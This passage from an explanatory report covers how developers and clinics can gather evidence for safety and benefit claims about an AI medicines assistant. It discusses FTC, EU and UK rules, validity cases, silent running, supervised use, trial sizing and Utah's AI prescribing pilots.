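Even if the assistant isn't a medical device, the company's letter could draw scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. For health claims, it requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Under its 2022 guidance on health products, which also covers apps, this generally means randomised controlled trials in people. The FTC doesn't accept customers' anecdotes as a substitute.

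The FTC also considers what an advertisement implies. A clinic would probably read "20,000 trouble-free sessions" as a claim that the assistant is safe for patients. Even if the phrase is literally true, the company would need evidence for that implied claim too. The evidence has to fit the advertised product and the people who will use it. A trial of version 2.1 with healthy students wouldn't be enough to support a claim about version 2.3 for patients over 75.

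### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must show with clinical evidence that its device is safe and achieves its intended benefit. As in the US, sales material helps define the device's intended purpose. Software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale, so an assistant that advises on doses would probably need one.

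The regulation is more specific than FDA about where clinical data can come from. It accepts clinical investigations of the device, published studies of an equivalent device, peer-reviewed reports of clinical experience, and clinically relevant information from surveillance after launch. An ordinary demo before launch fits none of these categories. After launch, logs from real use can contribute through surveillance, so it helps to keep demo sessions and production traffic in separate files.

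The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose, and suited to the place and setting where people will use it. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Mukundan and colleagues point out that Article 10 also covers developers' assumptions about what their data measure. A company that used its demo log as test data would therefore have to explain why it treats a session without complaints as a safe one.

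Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers tests of high-risk AI in real-world conditions before launch. As adopted in 2024, it applies to a list of uses, such as recruitment and emergency triage, rather than to AI medical devices in general. Tests of those devices on patients come under the medical device rules for clinical investigations. Under Article 60, the developer must submit a plan to the authorities, get their approval and, in most cases, obtain participants' informed consent. A test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. An open website with a consent notice wouldn't meet these conditions.

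Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. Production logs therefore have a clear role, but only after launch and as part of a planned monitoring system.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028. On either timetable, the rules don't yet apply to these devices as of December 2026, but the Medical Device Regulation already does.

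Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has worked through questions about evidence with individual companies in a test programme called the AI Airlock. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that at a conference in October 2026, British and American officials discussed their continuing work on new frameworks for regulating generative AI.

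### Writing down the step from data to claim

None of these rules covers how a company should argue from a particular log to a particular claim. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework offers some help. Under MEASURE 2.5, developers should demonstrate before deployment that a system is valid and reliable. Mukundan and colleagues note that the accompanying playbook distinguishes construct, internal and external validity. The playbook also recommends that developers document their assumptions, consult experts in the field and respond when people use the system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

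Mukundan and colleagues propose a Validity Case, which turns similar advice into seven questions. An honest medicines company might give the answers below.

| Question | Answer for the medicines assistant |
| --- | --- |
| What claim will support the decision? | Fewer than 1 harmful answer per 2,000 conversations with the clinic's patients |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Only where physicians graded the answers, because visitors rarely complain |
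| What could undermine the inference? | Most visitors may have had no real need, and some left out medicines they take |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | It mostly doesn't: no confirmed patients, no Spanish and an older version |
| What reliance is justified? | Drafting answers that a nurse checks before the patient gets them |
| Who must answer a challenge? | A named person at the company, another at the clinic, and an outside assessor |
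| When must reliance change? | After a new model, a new group of patients or a confirmed harmful answer |

The company can describe the assistant's general abilities and known weaknesses, but the clinic has to justify using it with its own patients and staff. Mukundan and colleagues want an independent assessor when errors could be severe or when the people involved have a reason to be lenient. The assessor shouldn't average the answers into one score, because strong evidence on one question could then hide a serious gap in the evidence on another.

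The assessor can reach four findings. If a claim has no clear meaning, as with "ready for the clinic's patients", the company must reword or withdraw it. If the claim is clear but the evidence is too weak, the company can gather more evidence, narrow the claim or postpone it. The limit of 1 in 2,000 would probably get this finding. If the evidence supports a limited use, such as drafting for a nurse, the clinic may allow only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the clinic must suspend the affected use and review what has already happened to patients.

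A company could fill in all seven boxes without learning anything new. It might answer the question about why the evidence applies with "20,000 sessions", add two pages on its quality procedures, and give the clinic a document that looks more rigorous than the original letter. Busy reviewers may check that every box has an answer without judging the answers. FDA's approach carries a similar risk, since the company writes its own assessment of relevance and reliability.

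Mukundan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a completed template gives no assurance by itself, and that nobody has tested whether the Validity Case improves decisions. They suggest checking whether different assessors reach consistent findings and whether people affected by errors get a remedy. They also want limits on use to appear in the software and in staff procedures, because a limit stated only in a technical document may have no effect. For example, if the clinic allows the assistant only to draft answers for a nurse, the software shouldn't have a button that sends those answers straight to the patient.

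A reviewer can make empty paperwork harder to produce by asking for the records behind it. In the medicines case, those would be the dated protocol, the number of sessions the company deleted at each step, and a random sample of transcripts that the reviewer picks and an outside physician grades. The reviewer can also ask which result would have made the company narrow its claim. If the company can't name one, the evidence probably had little influence on its conclusion.

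## Gathering evidence that supports clinical use

A company that wants its evidence to influence its conclusion has to collect data that could prove that conclusion wrong. The medicines company can start most cheaply with the demo.

### A better demo

The sign-in question suggested earlier separates people with a real need from people just trying out the assistant. Developers could add a second question about whether the visitor plans to act on the answer. Free accounts would identify repeat visitors, and the server can save the version of the model, its instructions and its drug list with every reply. These changes take little work, but the logs will still leave out patients who would never open a demo.

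To reach those patients, the clinic could pick 2,000 people at random from its list and invite them to use a supervised copy of the assistant the next time they have a question about a medicine. Suppose 600 do. They are self-selected too, but the clinic knows the ages and prescriptions of the other 1,400, so an analyst can check how the two groups differ and reweight. The clinic also knows what the 600 take, so it can measure how often people leave out a medicine when they describe their problem, which it couldn't do with logs from an open demo. If physicians found no harmful answers in 600 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would be 0.5%, ten times the clinic's limit, so this sample is mainly useful for finding common problems.

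Two weeks later, the clinic could ask the same people whether they followed the answer and whether they became unwell. Those who became very ill may not reply. If 480 of the 600 reply and none reports an injury, the share injured could still be as high as 20%, because the other 120 might all have been injured. With consent, the clinic can check the medical records of people who don't reply.

### Linking chats to a clinical measure

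Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, linked logs to a clinical measure. They recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the US, UK and Canada through the survey site Prolific. With informed consent, these people donated their chat histories, 187,093 conversations in all, and completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms in the previous two weeks. Of the 766, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

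In a subset of conversations weighted towards health, people with these higher scores sought support about twice as often as the others (11.3% of conversations versus 5.3%). But ChatGPT suggested professional help at nearly the same rate in both groups (16.9% and 16.0%). An ordinary log couldn't have shown this because it doesn't record which users have symptoms.

The study also suggests that a company can't work out who is ill from what people type. Sehgal and colleagues trained a model to predict from people's language whether they scored 10 or more, and its AUC was only 0.59. It found fewer than half of the 195 people who did, and about two thirds of the people it flagged scored below 10. The model had an average of 244 conversations per person to learn from, whereas a visitor to the medicines demo may type only three messages. The company will therefore have to ask visitors about their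 health or, with their permission, check their records.

The participants were a convenience sample, and an AI model applied the labels for support-seeking and professional help without validation. The questionnaire covers two weeks, while a chat history can go back much further, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. A medicines company would learn more by measuring patients' health before and after they use the assistant.

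### What conversations can test and what they can't

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of assumption behind a test of medical AI. Task assumptions concern the conversations, for example that patients describe their symptoms as fully as the test questions do. Researchers can check these with conversations alone. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, and checking them requires a behavioural study or a trial.

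To show how much each kind can matter, Raman and colleagues reanalysed the trial by Bean and colleagues, relaxing one assumption at a time.

| Who describes the case and who gives the final answer | Share with a relevant condition | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors describe it in one message, the model answers | 95% | |
| Participants describe it in one message, the model answers | 83% | 12 points |
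| Participants describe it over a conversation, the model answers | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants have the conversation and answer for themselves | 34% | 30 points |

Task assumptions account for 31 points of the gap and outcome assumptions for 30. The division of the 31 points into 12 and 19 depends on the order in which the team relaxed the assumptions, but the total doesn't. These figures come from one trial, so the task and outcome shares may be less equal in others.

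Raman and colleagues recommend testing the task assumptions first, then ranking the outcome assumptions and running behavioural studies or trials on the most important ones. They answer the objection that this costs too much by arguing that the first step needs only a few samples from the place where people will use the system. A few samples can show that patients leave things out, but showing that harmful answers occur in fewer than 1 in 2,000 conversations requires many more.

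### Silent running

In silent running, an AI system processes real cases as they arrive, but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which radiologists couldn't see the AI's findings, which the team reviewed afterwards. At the medicines clinic, a nurse would answer patients' messages as usual while the assistant drafted replies that nobody sent.

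Silent running gives the company the clinic's actual mix of cases, which a demo does not. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* emphasises this advantage. Silent running also puts no patient at risk while physicians grade the 6,000 conversations that the clinic's limit requires. If two physicians each spend three minutes on every draft, the grading takes 600 hours in total.

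In silent running, only a chatbot's first reply is realistic, because nobody answers its questions, such as what else the patient takes. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running also can't directly show whether a tool reduces clinicians' workload.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. The sepsis model's uneven results across hospitals are a good argument for requiring them.

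### Supervised use

In the next stage, the nurse reviews and corrects each draft before the patient gets it. The clinic can learn whether patients answer the assistant's questions, whether it saves nurses time, and whether nurses catch its mistakes.

Measuring how many mistakes nurses catch is difficult because harmful drafts are rare and the ones nurses miss may go unnoticed. The clinic could plant errors in 50 drafts and have software block those drafts from reaching patients. If nurses catch 45, their detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. If 1 draft in 500 is harmful, about 1 in 5,000 patients would get a harmful answer. At the lowest detection rate in the interval, it would be about 1 in 2,300, which is within the clinic's limit. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and that nurses stay alert after months of good drafts.

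DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report about early clinical evaluations like this one. Its experts had mixed opinions on changing the AI system during an evaluation. *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* explains that such changes have advantages but can make the results harder to interpret. A reasonable compromise for the clinic is to allow changes at this stage, log each one, and restart the count of clean conversations whenever the model or its instructions change.

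Nurses may like the assistant even if it doesn't help patients. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which AI advice led health workers to rethink their diagnoses and test orders. The workers preferred the notes written with the AI's help, but they didn't get better at deciding which patients needed a test.

### A randomised trial

Only a comparison with similar patients who don't have the assistant can show that it improves their health. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients make a serious mistake with their medicines in six months, and the company hopes to reduce that to 7.5%. The number of patients needed in each group is

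$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, $z_1$ depends on how strict the significance threshold is, and $z_2$ on how likely the trial should be to detect a real effect. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, each group needs about 2,000 patients. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends p < 0.005 for novel claims, which raises the number to about 3,400.

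The same guidelines tell researchers to keep the model version fixed and to watch for people in the control group using AI anyway. Many of the clinic's control patients could ask ChatGPT at home, which would make the assistant's effect look smaller than it would against no AI at all. A control group with access to ChatGPT is still the right comparison for a clinic deciding whether to add the assistant to what its patients already have.

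Even a randomised trial can provide weak evidence. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarises an earlier review of 39 trials of AI-assisted tools. Results favoured the AI in 77% of the trials, but only 21% had a low overall risk of bias, and small samples were a common weakness.

Even a good trial would be too small to study rare harms. If each of the 2,000 patients using the assistant had one conversation with it, a harm rate exactly at the clinic's limit would produce one harmful answer on average.

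### Monitored release

After release, the clinic can collect far more conversations, including ones held under ordinary staffing and with later versions of the assistant. But it loses the control group unless it plans for one. A chain of clinics could keep a comparison group for a while by introducing the assistant at one site after another in random order.

The company and the clinic should agree beforehand on what would stop them from going further. These limits are examples.

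| Before starting | Stop if |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised use | More than 1 in 500 hidden drafts is harmful, or drafts in Spanish are clearly worse |
| The randomised trial | Nurses miss more than a fifth of planted errors, or spend longer correcting drafts than writing replies |
| Monitored release | The trial finds no useful benefit, or more injuries with the assistant |
| Release at more clinics | Harmful answers in a regular random sample exceed the limit, or the company changes the model without repeating the silent stage |

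### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes topical acne treatments. Adults scan their faces with a phone and answer questions about their medical history. The pilot covers only mild and moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

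ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
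| 3 | Everyone after that | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

By the rule of three, seeing no serious events in 100 patients would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Even that bound applies to the AI and two physicians together, because the physicians could reject a dangerous prescription before anyone used it. Stage 2 is the first test of the AI prescribing alone, and seeing no serious events in 500 patients would lower the bound to 0.6%. If the treatments cause a serious event in 1 patient in 10,000, there is about a 95% chance of seeing none in 500, so only a much more dangerous AI is likely to miss the target.

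Meeting the agreement target also wouldn't show that the true rate of agreement is above 95%. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. An AI with a true rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of meeting the target. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95% would require no more than one disagreement in 100. Neither target measures whether patients' acne improves.

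In stage 3, physicians would probably see an obvious reaction because patients would report it. A poor choice of treatment that causes no complaint has only a 10% chance of review. If the AI made ten such choices in a month, the sample would have a 35% chance of including none of them.

Other pilots in Utah, which let AI renew existing prescriptions, cover more cases in their early stages. Legion Health needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Nine disagreements in 1,000 would put the true rate of disagreement below about 1.7%, while five in 100 would put it below about 11%. Doctronic's pilot also reviews 250 patients beforehand and 1,000 afterwards, according to Healthesystems.

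After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Physicians were still authorising every renewal, so these results apply only to supervised use. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under adversarial use, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users substantially less likely. The office kept these two findings separate, and a company analysing a demo should do the same.

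Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also allows the company to publish facts about the pilot but not to imply that the state endorses its technology. Nolla may not disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output. It may give de-identified data to outside auditors approved by the office, and an auditor's report on stage 2 would be more useful to other states than the number of patients treated.

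### Cost and delay

The best argument for early release is that patients are already going without care. Sunil quotes Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, as saying AI will matter most when it helps people "get care they otherwise would not receive". For someone who can't afford a dermatologist, the alternative to an imperfect prescription may be no prescription. Trials are also expensive, as *AI as an intervention* acknowledges, and their results can be out of date by the time they appear. The trial of AI Consult in Kenya tested a tool that ran on GPT-4o, and its results came out in 2026. *Principles and Guidelines* concedes that AI changes too fast for traditional experiments to keep up. Requiring a new trial for every version would keep patients on old models or keep AI out of clinics altogether.

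However, early release makes patients the test subjects, and the harm may be hard to notice. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to Doctronic's pilot because each renewal is a chance to check for side effects and drug interactions. Without that check, the board warned, patients may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. They might never connect this with the AI or report it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase, which answers the concern only for that phase.

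Supporters of trials can also reply that some results still apply after the model is replaced. Raman and colleagues attributed about half of the gap to what people did with the answers, and people's habits may change more slowly than AI models do.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the medicines assistant would serve 20,000 patients a year for three years. With probability $p$ it prevents 25 serious mistakes per 1,000 patients, and otherwise it causes 50. A one-year trial would reveal which, and the company would then release it for the remaining two years only if it helps. The expected numbers of mistakes prevented are

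$$\text{release now: } 60\,\left[25p - 50(1-p)\right] \qquad \text{trial first: } 40 \times 25p$$

Releasing now is better only if $p$ is above about 86%. If monitoring could reliably detect the harm after one year and stop it, the threshold would fall to 67%. But that would be difficult without a control group, because mistakes with medicines are common anyway. If new versions made the trial's result useless after a year, most of the reason to wait would disappear.

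Early release with close review is defensible for mild acne, where a bad outcome is usually reversible. Wrong answers about doses can cause severe harm, and a demo gives the company little basis for being 86% sure of a benefit, so it should run the trial for those questions. To limit costs, it can repeat the silent stage for every new version and the trial only after a major change in how patients use the assistant.

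### Four claims about the medicines assistant

Suppose the demo's log includes the conversation imagined earlier, in which version 2.1 told a visitor to double a dose when that would be dangerous. The table shows how well the log supports one claim of each kind.

| Claim | Does the log support it? | Missing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant can give dangerous advice about a double dose | Yes, for version 2.1 | Repeated runs of the same conversation on version 2.3 |
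| Version 2.3 makes fewer errors than version 2.1 | In part | Answers from version 2.3, and questions from the clinic's patients |
| Fewer than 1 in 2,000 of the clinic's conversations would contain a harmful answer | No | At least 6,000 graded conversations with the clinic's patients |
| The assistant helps patients take their medicines correctly | No | A comparison with patients who don't have it |

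One confirmed case is enough to support the first claim, but a few safe answers wouldn't prove that the developers fixed the problem in version 2.3. Even if version 2.3 answers safely 20 times in a row, it could still give the dangerous answer up to 14% of the time.

The log contains no answers from version 2.3, but it does contain 20,000 sessions' worth of questions that the company can put to both versions. Physicians would grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If version 2.1 alone fails on 80 questions and version 2.3 alone fails on 45, the difference is

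$$\frac{80 - 45}{\sqrt{80 + 45}} \approx 3.1$$

standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. That would establish which version is better for the demo's visitors, though the order could still reverse at the clinic.

The log covers the wrong people and has too few relevant sessions to support the third claim. Even if all 2,000 sessions from visitors with a real need had no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would be 0.15%, three times the clinic's limit. The 6,000 conversations should come from different patients, include Spanish speakers and use version 2.3. If physicians find one harmful answer, the clinic will need about 9,500 conversations instead.

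The log provides no evidence for the fourth claim, even if many visitors thanked the assistant. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for claims of this kind, and the company could fill in everything except the results before starting its trial. The claim would then read, "Among adults at this clinic who take a prescription medicine, access to version 2.3 changed the share who made a serious mistake by X percentage points (interval Y to Z) over six months, compared with the clinic's usual phone line."
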